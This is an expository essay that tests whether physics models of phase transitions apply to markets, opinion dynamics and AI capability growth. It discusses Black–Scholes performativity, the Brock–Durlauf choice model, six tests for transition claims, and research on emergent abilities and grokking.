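An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, on or before a set date. The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for its value in 1973. A trader can look up almost all the formula's inputs, but not the share's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates. When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April that year, options cost 30 to 40% more than the formula implied. Mathew Gladstein, one of the first traders to use the formula, telephoned Scholes in a panic and told him that his model was a joke. Scholes checked it and persuaded him that it was right, so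 Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options. Prices soon fell towards the formula's values.

Volatility is a property of the share, so if the formula is right, all options on the same share should imply the same volatility. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on a share that implied different volatilities, then buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Trades like these push the two prices together. When the economist Mark Rubinstein tested whether the volatilities agreed, they broadly did, and MacKenzie and Bamford suspect that traders who used the formula had helped to produce this result. In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) uses the term performativity for the way economists' theories change the economy when people use them, in this case by making it more like the theory.

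This does not mean that any formula would have come true if important people had proposed it. MacKenzie himself calls that view crude, as Healy (2006) notes. Gladstein sold options because he expected to profit, and traders who relied on a badly wrong formula would have lost money to those who did not.

Use of the formula may later have made it less accurate. In the 1980s, many large investors used it to protect against a fall in the stock market, by selling shares or futures as prices dropped. Under the formula, an investor who wants to insure 100 shares against falling below today's price should hold 54 shares at first, 33 if the price drops by 10%, and 15 if it drops by 20%. (This assumes volatility of 20% a year, a year left on the insurance and no interest.) If many investors follow this rule, their sales lower the price further, which requires more sales. On 19 October 1987, the futures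 that these investors mostly traded fell by 29%. Under the formula's assumptions, the probability of such a fall was 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

Since the crash, options have implied different volatilities in a way the formula does not allow. MacKenzie and Bamford call this kind of effect counterperformativity, though they cannot say how much the insurers contributed to the crash. *On Performativity* (2017) also disputes that the formula ever became self-fulfilling, arguing that the crash proves the market had never matched the formula's assumptions.

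A model can include this kind of feedback. Suppose each 1% fall leads insurers to sell enough to lower the price by a further g%. The total fall is then 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) per cent if g is below 1. At g = 0.5 the selling doubles the original fall, and at g = 1 the sum grows without limit. The threshold at g = 1 comes from feedback, much like the epidemic threshold at R = 1. Someone who knew how much the insurers would sell, and how far their sales would move prices, could have estimated g before the crash.

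Economists have a more general version of this reply, known as the Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that statistical relations from the past are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) explain that if people look ahead, a visible change in policy changes their forecasts and therefore their decisions. The economist Herschel Grossman points out that the same idea also gave economists a way to build new models in which people take account of how the economy works when they form expectations.

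But including the feedback does not always make prediction possible again. Suppose the members of the two-opinion group cannot see one another and respond instead to a published forecast of the lead, f, with β = 1.5 and no bias. The actual lead will be tanh(1.5f), so a forecast of 0.50 produces a lead of 0.64. The only forecasts that come true are 0.86, 0 and −0.86. Whoever publishes the forecast can therefore choose among three results, even though the equation describes the group perfectly.

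Törnberg and Uitermark think that AI could bring richer feedback into simulations, since agents built on large language models can argue about norms and reinterpret them. But researchers would no longer know exactly why an agent acted as it did, as they do when they write its rules themselves. The models' training data also include much published social science, so the agents may recognize a situation and act out a known finding.

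### Rules and institutions change

Chemists can treat atoms as stable because a chemical reaction rearranges electrons but does not change the nucleus, which would take roughly a million times more energy. Jensen argues that people have no such stable core, because their experiences and the people they meet change what they want. If so, a modeller cannot start with fixed individuals and add their interactions afterwards. Society also lacks conservation laws. Jensen credits these laws with keeping climate models reliable over long periods and in changing conditions.

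Institutions can change at the same time as the thing a researcher wants to measure. The Chicago options exchange opened at almost exactly the same time as traders began to use the Black–Scholes formula. Before then, brokers had sold options as individual contracts, often to the public, but on the exchange professionals competed to buy and sell standard ones. This change could have lowered prices by itself, and MacKenzie and Bamford say nobody can be certain how much of the fall in prices came from the formula.

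Physicists can reply that the rules only have to change slowly compared with the process being modelled. The jam in Sugiyama's experiment appeared within about ten minutes, and a driver's habits need not change much in that time. An objection to universal laws also doesn't apply to a model of one group that researchers have measured over a limited period. Such a model requires only that the regularity it describes lasts while the model is in use, even if people can undo any regularity.

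This reply is weaker near a transition, where recovery slows down. If the members of the two-opinion group reconsider once a month, a disturbance at β = 0.99 takes more than eight years to fade. A voting system or a social network could easily change in that time. A society might therefore never reach the state the equation predicts near a critical point, which is where physicists expect universality.

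### A few powerful actors do not average out

An average is steady only if no single member counts for much. The average of a million equal and independent choices fluctuates 0.1% as much as a single choice, while the average of five fluctuates 45% as much. If one company accounts for 30% of a market and a million small ones share the rest, the market-weighted average fluctuates 30% as much as a single company, and adding another million small companies makes almost no difference.

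The 1987 crash shows how much can depend on a few people. The next morning, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where investors traded the futures that had fallen by 29%, was still waiting for $400 million it needed to open. Leo Melamed, a leading figure at the exchange, telephoned an executive at Continental Illinois Bank, who told him she could do nothing. Then the bank's chairman happened to walk in and approved the money, with three minutes to spare. MacKenzie attributes the rescue to a verbal agreement among three people who knew and trusted one another. A model of the feedback between prices and sales might have shown that the market was fragile, but it could not have predicted that the chairman would walk in.

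*Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical example of a few unusual people changing the outcome for everyone. In its model city, everyone's ideal neighbourhood is half full. Two-fifths of the homes are occupied, so everyone could live in such a neighbourhood if some others stayed empty. But when people move only to increase their own satisfaction, they crowd into neighbourhoods that are about 71% full, and their average satisfaction is 0.59 out of 1.

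A few residents are altruists, who move only if it raises the total satisfaction of the whole city. They leave crowded neighbourhoods and gather in an emptier one until enough people live there that others want to join. The altruists then move on and do the same elsewhere. If each neighbourhood has room for 200 people, about 58 altruists are enough to start this process, and 100 bring the average satisfaction to almost 1, however large the city is. In a city of 80,000 people, 100 altruists are one person in 800. Physicists found this effect and could calculate its threshold, so it is stronger evidence against ignoring rare individuals than against using physics. Jensen and colleagues warn that their model does not apply directly to real cities.

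A handful of companies decide which of the most powerful AI models to train, when to release them and what to let them do, and a few governments decide what to permit and what to buy. With so few decision-makers, the law of large numbers does not average out their individual choices. Marres summarizes an argument by the sociologists Nick Gane and Roger Burrows that the push to make social science depend on AI is about political economy, which people miss when they treat it as a question of method. She also cites computer scientists who warn that buying AI systems as public infrastructure can transfer authority over norms to the companies that develop the systems.

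In the two-opinion group at β = 1.5, for example, a shared bias of just over 0.138 overturns a settled majority. If that bias comes from the default answers of an AI assistant that everyone uses, one company can set it. The equation might still predict how the group will respond, but the timing of the transition would depend on the company's decision.

Millions of people and firms also decide for themselves how to use AI, and their average behaviour might be steadier. But if they all consult the same few systems, their choices are no longer independent. If any two people's choices have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million choices still fluctuates 32% as much as a single choice.

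Concentrated power could also make society easier to predict. Jensen argues that physicists' models work partly because physicists first simplify nature in the laboratory, much as a trainer tames a tiger for the circus. The traffic experiment in the Nagoya Dome simplified driving in this way, with identical cars on a circular track, although its threshold was close to that of a real expressway. To do the same with society, someone would have to make people behave more uniformly. Jensen's example is the social credit system that China was developing when he wrote, which aimed to track people and reward or punish their behaviour. He thinks it might well improve predictions, but is not sure he wants to help tame people, "at least not without their consent".

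## The view that each borrowed model must be tested on its own

A physicist's model of traffic can be right even if a model of opinion built from the same mathematics is wrong. Several philosophers of science therefore judge each model in social physics separately. They ask why the model's equations should hold in the new field and which measurements show that they do.

### Equations that travel between sciences

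Paul Humphreys uses the word "template" for an equation that scientists apply in many fields. In *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (2019), he argues that a purely mathematical template contains no information about the world, and that all of that information is in the mapping, which specifies what each symbol stands for. In one popular template, a network grows as new points link to old ones, and a point's chance of gaining a link is proportional to the number it already has. The same equations can describe how scientists cite one another, if the points are articles and the links are citations, or social contact, if the points are people and the links are meetings. Evidence about citations doesn't show whether the equations describe social contact correctly.

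Many templates follow from a few explicit "construction assumptions", and Humphreys thinks that the best justification for using one in a new field is that those assumptions hold there. In 2005, Sidney Redner used over a million citations in the journal *Physical Review* to test the assumption that a paper gains citations in proportion to the number it already has, and found that it held for papers with up to a hundred citations. The evidence is weaker for the World Wide Web. Researchers often apply the template to it because the number of links per site seems to follow a power law, but other processes also produce power laws, so the pattern doesn't show how the links arose.

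The economist Richard Goodwin borrowed more carefully in 1967. He had noticed that wages and employment might rise and fall in a cycle, as predator and prey populations do. High employment raises wages, which cuts into profits and investment, so employment falls. Wages then grow more slowly than productivity until profits recover. The biologists' equations gave Goodwin the idea, but he derived his own from assumptions about wages and investment. Economists can therefore dispute his model on economic grounds alone.

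Knuuttila and Loettgers (2016), in *Model templates within and between disciplines*, add that a template needs a general idea as well as an equation. Their main example is the Ising model, the grid described earlier, where each member responds to its nearest neighbours. Its general idea is that members who align with their neighbours can produce order across the whole system. Physicists turned this model of a magnet into a model of a gas by treating "up" as a site with an atom and "down" as an empty site. Experiments agree with the gas model, and renormalization explains why it works.

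Social versions have no such support. In 2007 the physicists Dietrich Stauffer and Sorin Solomon rewrote Schelling's model of segregation as an Ising model, with tolerance in place of temperature. They suggested that tiny changes, such as a new sports centre or a citizens' campaign, might abruptly turn a polarized city into a mixed one. That could happen only if the city were already close to the critical tolerance, and they gave no way to measure how close a real city is. Another model treats each answer to a monthly survey about the economy as an atom that can be positive, neutral or negative. It reproduces the survey's ups and downs when the strength of influence is 1.68. But this number is the model's own critical value, and nobody derived it from measurements of how much respondents influence one another.

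Knuuttila and Loettgers also object that these social models have no order parameter corresponding to a magnet's magnetization. This objection seems too strong, since the surplus of positive over negative answers would serve as an order parameter for the survey. The lack of any separate measurement of influence is the more serious problem.

The template has worked better where modellers control the influences. Knuuttila and Loettgers, in *Magnets, Spins, and Neurons*, describe its successful transfer to neuroscience in the Hopfield model of memory. Each model neuron is on or off, like an atom that points up or down. The modeller sets the strengths of the connections, rather than guessing them, so that certain patterns become stable. Given part of a pattern, the network usually settles into the whole. This is only weak evidence about whether the brain works in the same way.

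Bradley and Thébault (2017), in *Models on the Move*, call this kind of transfer "migration" because the model comes to represent something entirely different. A physicist can use facts about iron to justify ignoring the differences between iron atoms, but an economist who ignores the differences between investors needs a new justification, based on facts about investors.

### Hesse's three parts of an analogy

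The philosopher Mary Hesse developed a way to sort out what an analogy supports. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, she compared the two things line by line in a table. The positive analogy consists of the features they are known to share, the negative analogy of their known differences, and the neutral analogy of the features nobody has checked yet. For the magnet and the two-opinion group, the table might begin as follows.

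| | Magnet | Group of people |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Each atom points up or down | Each person chooses A or B |
| Positive | Atoms tend to align with others | People often tend to agree with others |
| Negative | Two atoms pull on each other equally | A celebrity sways fans who do not sway her |
| Negative | Heat makes atoms flip at random | People can change their minds for reasons |
| Neutral | A lasting majority appears at a definite temperature | Does one appear at a definite strength of conformity? |
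| Neutral | A majority withstands an opposing field up to a limit | Does it withstand an opposing preference up to a limit? |

People who say that society will undergo a phase transition usually support the claim with known similarities between society and a physical system such as a magnet, but the transition itself is a similarity that hasn't been established. To infer it from the known similarities, they need what Hesse called a vertical relation, a link between features within the same system. In a magnet, alignment between neighbouring spins causes a lasting majority to point one way. The analogy is useful only if agreement between people could also cause a lasting majority, despite the differences between people and spins.

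Hesse also separated material analogies, where two things share actual features, from formal ones, where they share only an equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit as an example of a formal analogy. An engineer can reuse the pendulum equation's solutions for the circuit, but only because someone first established that the circuit obeys the same equation.

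Analogies are still a good source of hypotheses to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it did. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks, which also seemed reasonable beforehand. They searched the light that atoms emit for the regular frequencies of a vibrating fork, but the explanation for that light turned out to lie in quantum mechanics.

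### The magnet's equation without a magnet

In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (2001), the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf derive the two-opinion equation by starting from a person choosing between two options. Goodwin had likewise derived the predator–prey equations from economic assumptions. Brock and Durlauf knew the physics but did not use it in their derivation.

Suppose the employees of a large company each choose between two messaging apps, A and B. Everyone weighs three things.

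- Private benefit: A is worth b and B is worth −b, so A's advantage is 2b.
- Agreement with others: if a person expects A to lead by m, choosing A adds sm and choosing B subtracts the same amount. The number s is the value of agreement.
- Random taste: each person also has reasons that the economist cannot see, worth e_A for A and e_B for B.

The person chooses A if b + sm + e_A is greater than −b − sm + e_B. Rearranged, this condition is

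e_B − e_A < 2(b + sm).

Economists often assume that such differences in taste follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The probability that the difference is less than x is then 1/(1 + e^(−x/t)), where t measures how widely tastes vary. Putting 2(b + sm) in place of x gives the probability of choosing A:

1/(1 + e^(−2(b + sm)/t)) = ½{1 + tanh[(b + sm)/t]}.

The two sides are the same function written in different ways. Now let β = s/t and h = b/s. The right-hand side becomes ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}, exactly the rule that members of the two-opinion group followed. In a large company, A's actual lead is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B, which is tanh[β(m + h)]. Brock and Durlauf finally assume that people's expectations are correct, so the lead they expect is also the lead they produce:

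m = tanh[β(m + h)].

This is the equation of the mean-field magnet. The majority force β is now the value of agreement divided by the spread of tastes, both measured in money. Suppose using the same app as everyone else is worth €30 a month more than being the only person on the other one, so s is 15. If t is €10, tastes vary with a standard deviation of about €18, and β is 1.5. If everyone is on B and A becomes €3 a month better, h is 0.10 and seven in eight employees still choose B. The B majority survives until A is better by about €4.15. With the same spread of tastes, β reaches its threshold of 1 when agreement is worth €20 a month. Below that value, no majority can last once the other app is better.

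The logistic curve is chosen for convenience, and other distributions give different thresholds. In Bouchaud's restaurant example, which uses the same logic, replacing the bell curve of customers' limits with a logistic curve of the same standard deviation lowers the threshold from about €25 to about €22.

Anyone who accepts these assumptions about choice can use the equation without believing that people are like atoms. The assumptions may still be false. For example, employees may care about the five colleagues they write to most and ignore the company-wide average, or they may expect the wrong lead.

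Even if the assumptions are true, the company may not behave like a magnet over time. Heat constantly changes the random part of each atom's behaviour, whereas a person's taste in apps may stay the same for years. The equation for m is the same whether tastes change constantly or stay fixed, but a team of twenty on app B will eventually drift to A by chance if they keep changing, and will otherwise stay on B until the apps, the value of agreement or the membership changes.

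In the economic version, we can also ask whether the outcome is good for the people involved, a question that makes no sense for a magnet. Brock and Durlauf compare what people choose separately with what a planner would choose for all of them. In the example, a planner would move the whole company to A.

Brock and Durlauf say their model is well suited to explaining large differences in behaviour between groups. That is a reason to take it seriously, but weak evidence that it is true, because a model with two possible majorities can fit almost any pair of similar groups that behave differently by assigning a different majority to each group.

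### Six tests

Social scientists also borrowed models in the 1970s, when catastrophe theory was fashionable. The theory classifies how a smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden jump, and one of its standard shapes, the cusp, describes the two-opinion group near its threshold. Enthusiasts applied the theory to prison riots and stock-market crashes. The mathematics was sound, but Sussmann and Zahler concluded in a 1978 critique, quoted in Butts (2008), that many of these models were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist".

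Six tests can help to tell whether a claim about a phase transition in AI or society goes further than that.

1. A defined order parameter. Someone has to name a number that summarizes the collective state, and explain how to calculate it well enough that two researchers with the same data would get the same answer. The lead in a vote qualifies. "Society's dependence on AI" does not, until somebody says what to count.

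2. A control parameter measured independently. Researchers have to measure the supposed cause without using the effect it is meant to explain. In the Nagoya Dome they could count the cars. If they instead work out β from the lead, using β = arctanh(m)/m, the two-opinion equation fits every possible result. A 60–40 split gives β = 1.014 and a 93–7 split gives 1.5, so a good fit is no evidence at all.

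3. An individual rule measured before the group is observed. An experimenter can show people various splits between two equally attractive options and record what they choose. If 65% choose A when they see a 60–40 split in its favour, β is about 1.5, and the equation predicts that a large group will settle near 93–7. If the group settles at 70–30, the prediction is wrong.

4. Behaviour that changes with group size as predicted. If a group becomes a hundred times larger, the typical lead should shrink to a tenth if β is below 1, to about a third if β is exactly 1, and hardly at all if β is well above 1. Palacios (2020), in *Phase Transitions in Science*, argues that physicists can use the theory of infinite systems because they can tell how large a real system must be for the infinite limit to describe it well. The same should apply to a committee or a group of AI agents.

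5. Success on new data against a null model. The model should predict results that its makers did not use to build it, and do so better than a simple rule such as "next year will be like this year".

6. Simpler explanations ruled out. Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, separates three reasons why members of a group behave alike. Pupils at one school may get similar marks because each works harder when the others do, because they all benefit from having classmates from educated families, or because they have the same teachers. Only when pupils respond to one another's effort can a small change feed back on itself. Marks alone rarely show which reason applies. Random assignment helps, because an experimenter who decides at random which majority each person sees can rule out a common cause.

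The last test is often the hardest to pass. In their review of methods for detecting social influence, Blume, Brock, Durlauf and colleagues wrote that a mature "social econometrics" had yet to emerge. Brock and Durlauf, who derived the equation, were therefore well aware of how hard it is to apply.

The four readings of "phase transition" need different tests.

| Test | Sudden change | Threshold caused by feedback | Collective transition | Universality class |
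|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined order parameter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent control parameter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual rule measured first | No | No | Yes | Helpful |
| Predicted effect of group size | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New data against a null model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simpler explanations ruled out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The null model for a sudden change is the quantity's ordinary rate of change. The control parameter for a threshold caused by feedback is the strength of that feedback. A claim of universality also requires critical exponents that match across systems.

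### Objections from both sides

Physicists who look for universal laws think some of these tests are unnecessary. *Is economics the next physical science*, an article in Physics Today, contrasts physicists' quest for such laws with a social science that mostly documents differences. In *The social physics collective*, Perc (2019) writes that people in a collective often behave "no differently than particles in matter". If so, researchers don't need to measure how each person responds, because many different individual rules would produce the same large-scale result.

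This is a fair objection to the third test. Gu and colleagues' theory of the Pamplona crowd had no individual rule, but this was acceptable because the theory passed the test of new data. A model of opinion that predicted new groups equally well could also do without one. For universality claims, the table lists an individual rule as helpful rather than required because well-measured exponents could take its place. The objection is much weaker against the other tests. Someone who ignores individual detail still has to say what the order parameter is and show that the detail is irrelevant.

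The philosopher John Norton would question any general list of tests, because he thinks each analogy depends on facts about the particular case. Bartha, in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, replies that facts and general criteria both have a role. The six tests are general, but the evidence needed to pass them varies by case. For example, counting cars was enough in the Nagoya Dome, but models of opinion require an experiment.

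Interpretive critics such as Törnberg and Uitermark would object that the tests assume people's responses are more stable than they are. A value of β measured in an experiment describes how certain people responded to a certain question on a certain day. A majority shown on a screen may mean less to them than a majority of their friends.

Repeating the measurements would show how fast the parameters change, but a model can be very sensitive to small changes in them. Suppose the company's employees start to care a little less about using the same app, so that agreement is worth €24 a month instead of €30. This lowers β from 1.5 to 1.2, and the largest advantage A can have without displacing the B majority falls from €4.15 to about €1.13 a month. If A's advantage is €3 a month, the company would have stayed with B before the change but now switches to A.

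## Whether AI models change abruptly as they grow and train

Many predictions that AI will abruptly change society assume that AI's own abilities arrive abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In its best-known example, arithmetic, small versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding, subtracting and multiplying two- and three-digit numbers. The score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

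Wei and colleagues called this a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. Physicists define the term by how a system behaves as it grows, regardless of whether observers can foresee the change. Wei and colleagues did have a good example of poor foresight. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design was to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without a major change in design.

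### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets every step right is then p^L. For a 20-step task, this gives the following results.

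| Accuracy per step | Average steps correct, out of 20 | Tasks with all 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

A researcher who gives partial credit sees slow, steady progress from 16 correct steps out of 20 to nearly all 20, while one who accepts only perfect answers sees almost no success and then a jump. Small tests make the jump look sharper. At an accuracy of 0.75 per step, the model completes 0.3% of tasks, so a 100-question test will probably record a score of zero.

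Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, its performance at adding four-digit numbers improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest version did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

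Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps because multiple-choice tests showed them too. Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, however, because a model gets the point if it gives the right option the highest probability. A small shift in probabilities can therefore turn a wrong answer into a right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA, another Google model, on some of these tests using the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared.

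A jump of this kind is not a phase transition, because the steps do not influence one another and p^20 is a smooth curve. It can still matter a great deal, since real tasks often require every step to be correct. For example, one wrong line can stop a computer program from running at all.

Small gains in accuracy on each step also matter more as accuracy approaches 100%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that a model with accuracy p on each step can complete a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When they had real models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, the results departed from the formula because models that had made mistakes became more likely to make others. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem.

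Employers can turn a smooth improvement in AI into an abrupt change in who does the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues model a firm that can hand AI a chain of steps and have a person check only the final result (*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, 2026). Suppose an employee needs 60 minutes to do a 20-step job by hand and 10 minutes to check the AI's version, and reruns the AI whenever the check fails. If the AI gets each step right with probability p, the expected checking time is 10/p^20 minutes, which is 66 minutes at 91% accuracy per step and 53 minutes at 92%. The firm therefore switches all 20 steps to AI at about 91.4%, and the employee goes from doing every step to only checking the result, even though the expected checking time changes smoothly through that point.

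### What researchers have found since

The scoring explanation is incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted models' exam results during training against their loss, the text-prediction error that training reduces. Results on the MMLU exam began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability the model assigned to the right answer. This is evidence that the curve really bends, though it could bend smoothly.

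Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance differences between training runs can also produce jumps. Developers usually train one model of each size, which hides how much the result depends on chance. The researchers trained hundreds of small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in random details such as their starting weights. At many sizes, they fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

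The share of networks in the successful cluster rose gradually with size. If the chance of success climbs from 10% to 90% over several sizes, a laboratory that trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, and a second laboratory may see it at a different size. So the jump in a single series of models can be real even though the size at which it happens depends partly on chance.

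One change with network size was abrupt. Highly successful networks first appeared at three layers, well below the depth at which most networks succeeded. But layers can only be added in whole numbers, so this experiment cannot distinguish a jump from a steep curve.

Zhao and colleagues also reset the last layer of a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times, and retrained it on a mixture that was one-tenth MMLU questions. The resulting models again fell into two clusters. Those in one scored almost nothing because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, while those in the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the apparent jump in knowledge therefore came from whether the models followed the format.

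In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models to find what causes abrupt gains in ability. In one test, models had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. The probability they assigned to the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then shot up, at a different time in each of ten otherwise identical models. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. The jump coincided with new patterns in the models' attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier word contributes to the next prediction. One such pattern finds the earlier occurrence of the sequence and copies what followed it.

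Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a model saved just after the rise into the same model saved just before it. This produced most of the improvement at once, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were the bottleneck. However, the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters. The saved versions were also mostly 1,000 training steps apart, out of 143,000, so a change that looks instantaneous could have taken hundreds of steps.

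Abrupt changes can sometimes be predicted. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports a warning sign in small models that appears about 84% of the way to the new ability. That figure held up in blind tests but is still unexplained. The method requires knowing what precedes an ability, which nobody knows for most dangerous abilities. Developers also train each of their largest models only once, so they cannot measure how often a warning is false. Using scores that change smoothly does not solve the problem either. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that researchers struggle to predict how larger models will do on particular tasks, even with carefully chosen scores.

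### Models of learning with a true phase transition

Physics concepts describe some simplified networks literally. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) studies several, including the binary perceptron, which has n weights, each either +1 or −1. It classifies an example, which is a list of n random numbers, by multiplying each number by the corresponding weight and checking whether the sum is positive or negative. A learner gets m examples with the correct classifications and tries to work out the weights.

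The control parameter is α = m/n, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap, q, between the true weights and a typical set of weights that fits all the examples. This overlap is the share of weights that match minus the share that do not, like the lead in the two-opinion group. Guessing gives q = 0, and a perfect match gives q = 1.

For large n, the overlap has to satisfy two conditions at once:

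q = average of tanh(r + √r·z) and r = α·G(q).

Here r is the strength of the evidence about any one weight, and z is random noise that follows a bell curve. The function G increases with q because each classification depends on all the weights together. Weights that are still unknown obscure the effect of the others. As the learner estimates some weights more accurately, each example therefore reveals more about the rest, much as a majority in the two-opinion group attracts more members.

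This feedback makes q jump at α = 1.249. Just below that value, q is about 0.70, so a typical candidate has 85% of the weights right, and the best possible predictions are wrong for about 19% of new examples. Just above it, q is 1 and the error is zero. Physicists had predicted this transition decades earlier with a non-rigorous method, and Barbier and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer in the limit of large n.

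Finding the perfect solution in practice takes more data. The efficient algorithm that Barbier and colleagues analysed finds only a partly correct answer until α reaches about 1.493. With 1,000 weights and 1,400 examples, the data almost certainly determine the answer, but the algorithm will probably not find it. The threshold at 1.493 is a spinodal point, like the one at which the two-opinion group abandons the option its members like less. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that did better, and suspected that none exists.

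Whether a network that learns from data has this jump depends on its details. If some weights are zero and the others follow a bell curve, the error falls smoothly as the number of examples grows, with no transition.

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, found a transition in a network somewhat closer to a language model, with a single attention layer that reads random "sentences" of two words. With little data, the best solution relies on the words' positions. Above a critical ratio of training examples to the number of values representing each word, it relies on their meaning. But the theory predicts which solution is best, not which one training finds. Cui and colleagues had to start training close to each solution to reach it reliably. From random starting points, the network could end up at either one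 or get stuck elsewhere.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, show that abrupt changes like these can coexist with the smooth power laws that describe how the loss of large models falls as they grow. In their model, a network learns many features of unequal importance. As data accumulate, it learns each feature in a sudden jump, starting with the most important. The total error follows a power law because it combines many small jumps at different points. If the importance of the features falls in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, four times as much data doubles the number of features learned and halves the error. The derivation is not rigorous, but simulations agree with it. It assumes that features do not interact, which is doubtful for the abilities of a real language model.

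### Grokking

The best experimental case of abrupt change is grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, suddenly, starts to get new ones right. Power and colleagues documented it in 2022 in networks trained on small mathematical tasks. A common task is addition on a clock with, for example, 97 hours, where 90 + 10 = 3. The addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, and the network trains on some of them and has to fill in the rest.

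*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that most explanations of the sudden rise in the score describe a competition between a solution that memorizes and one that generalizes. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which can gradually favour the solution that generalizes. Some researchers have also found measures of progress inside the network that change continuously, so the sudden rise may partly reflect slow changes that the score does not measure.

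Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested whether grokking is a true phase transition. Their control parameter was the fraction of the addition table that the network saw in training, rather than training time. Their order parameter measured how concentrated the network's internal activity was in a few patterns. They also varied the size of the problem by using clocks with different prime numbers of hours, and trained 50 networks in each condition, for a total of 6,500 in the main addition experiment.

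The change became sharper on larger clocks, as it should in a phase transition. The threshold was estimated using a statistic that takes the same value there for every clock size. This gave a fraction of about 0.39, and about 0.42 in a follow-up with clocks of up to 397 hours. Otherwise identical runs differed most near the threshold, and the peak in these differences kept growing with the size of the clock. A formula in which the peak grows without limit fitted much better than one in which it levels off, as it would if the curve were merely steep.

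This is stronger evidence than most claims about phase transitions in AI have, but it covers only one task and one kind of network. Bi and colleagues compared only two simple formulas for the peak. They also made the problem larger while keeping the network the same size, so on much bigger clocks the network might run out of capacity and the pattern might change. They could not tell whether the transition is continuous or abrupt. Results on the largest clocks suggested an abrupt one, but the 50 runs did not split into the two groups expected near an abrupt transition.

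Theory only partly explains grokking. Bi and colleagues list several incompatible explanations, including an abrupt mean-field transition, a continuous critical transition and slow relaxation like that of glass. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the delay between memorizing and generalizing. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a power law to the time when generalization starts across 384 training set-ups. A fitted law can help with forecasting, but it doesn't explain why the timing follows that law. No one has shown that findings from models trained on addition tables are a good guide to the abilities of large language models.

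### Between a network and a society

Even a proven transition in a network would be little help in predicting when society will change, because companies have to deploy the model first, and that decision also depends on costs and laws outside the network. In the earlier example, the firm switched to AI at an accuracy of 91.4% per step. If each attempt also costs as much as ten minutes of the employee's pay, the threshold rises to 94.7%. If the law requires a person to check every step and each check takes four minutes, checking takes 80 minutes in total and the firm never switches, however good the model is.

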